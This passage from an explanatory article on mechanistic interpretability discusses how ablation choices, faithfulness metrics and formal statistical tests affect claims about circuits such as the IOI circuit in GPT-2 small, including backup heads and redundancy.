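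Miller and colleagues argue that some of this disagreement has no single right answer, because the ablation method partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a small transformer compiled from a program rather than trained. One of its edges carries only information about word positions. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it because positions are the same on every prompt. Similarly, an IOI circuit tested with zero ablation must compute that a name comes next, while one tested with mean ablation only has to determine which name.

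More recent work has tried to make the score itself more stable. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, including questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Let $M$ be the model's score on the question, $M'$ its score on a corrupted version and $C$ the circuit's score. The usual measure is

$$\frac{C - M'}{M - M'}$$

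It can behave strangely when $M$ and $M'$ are close. On one question, $M$ was −0.04, $M'$ was −0.16 and $C$ was 0.10, so the circuit appeared to recover more than twice the model's performance. Wu and Barez propose instead

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{M - C}{M - M'}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

which stays between 0 and 1 and penalizes a circuit equally for scoring too high or too low. That circuit now gets 0. But the new measure still compares only outputs, so with a corrupted score of 0 it would give the dormant circuit {B} the same 0.9 as the old one.

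### Formal tests of published circuits

The other 2024 study, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to six circuits:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
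- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing a random edge that the researchers added to the circuit and assumed to be useless.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
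| Later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 small circuits are still far from arbitrary, since both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Some of those edges may be redundant rather than irrelevant. The minimality test measures the effect of removing one edge while keeping the rest of the circuit. An edge from S fails this test while the edge from T remains, and an edge from a dormant backup also fails. A circuit that deliberately includes backups can therefore fail this test and still satisfy Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, which lets the researcher remove other components first.

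The study also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from altered prompts, removing either the IOI circuit or the later-year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a circuit passes unless the data show a problem, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests miss one.

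### From "barely hurts" to a defensible claim

A small effect from removing a component does not show that the component is unimportant, as with component A in the toy example. A researcher who repeats Gong and colleagues' removal of the three name movers and sees the logit difference fall by 0.28 from 2.57 might report that removing these heads barely hurts, but should not conclude from this that the heads are unimportant.

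Each further test allows the researcher to say something more specific. The costs below are additional runs per prompt.

| Test | What the researcher can say | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the three heads | "With zero ablation on these prompts, the model keeps 89% of its logit difference." | 1 run |
| Measure their direct effect | "In the intact model, these heads write about 2.5 logits in favour of the right name. Later changes make up for most of that when they are gone." | Almost nothing |
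| Remove them together with the eight backups | "The two groups partly cover for each other. Losing both costs 1.30, about twice the sum of the separate losses." | 2 runs |
| Search again with all eleven heads removed | "No other single head we tested has an effect above our threshold once these eleven are gone." (only if true) | 134 runs |

The figure of 2.5 is an estimate. When the name movers were ablated, the direct contributions of all the other heads rose by about 2.3 in total, while the output fell by 0.28. If the MLP layers and normalization changed little, the name movers must have been contributing roughly the sum of the two, which is about nine times the drop in output. Part of that contribution only offset the negative heads, so the estimate doesn't measure the name movers' net value to the model either.

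The joint removal gives evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't show whether the backups changed their behaviour or were active in parallel all along. Gong and colleagues' freezing test, which takes one more run, would help distinguish these possibilities. Repeating the joint removal with random heads in place of the backups would show whether the extra damage is specific to the backups.

The repeated search is hypothetical, but it might well find more backups, since about half of the logit difference remains with all eleven heads removed. A single unsuccessful search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Wu and Barez sometimes failed to find a small, faithful circuit for a question but found one when they searched with a paraphrase of it.

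A researcher would need to find three small effects before calling a head unimportant for a task: its direct effect, its total effect and its effect after other components are removed. The last is the hardest to check. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every pair takes 10,296 runs per prompt, and testing every group of three takes another 487,344. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, before counting MLP layers or individual neurons.

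All these tests could therefore miss a backup that acts only after some untested combination of removals. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the results also apply only to the kinds of prompts the researcher used. A head that does nothing on IOI may be essential for another task. The tests also cannot rule out that some of the compensation is a side effect of the ablation itself.
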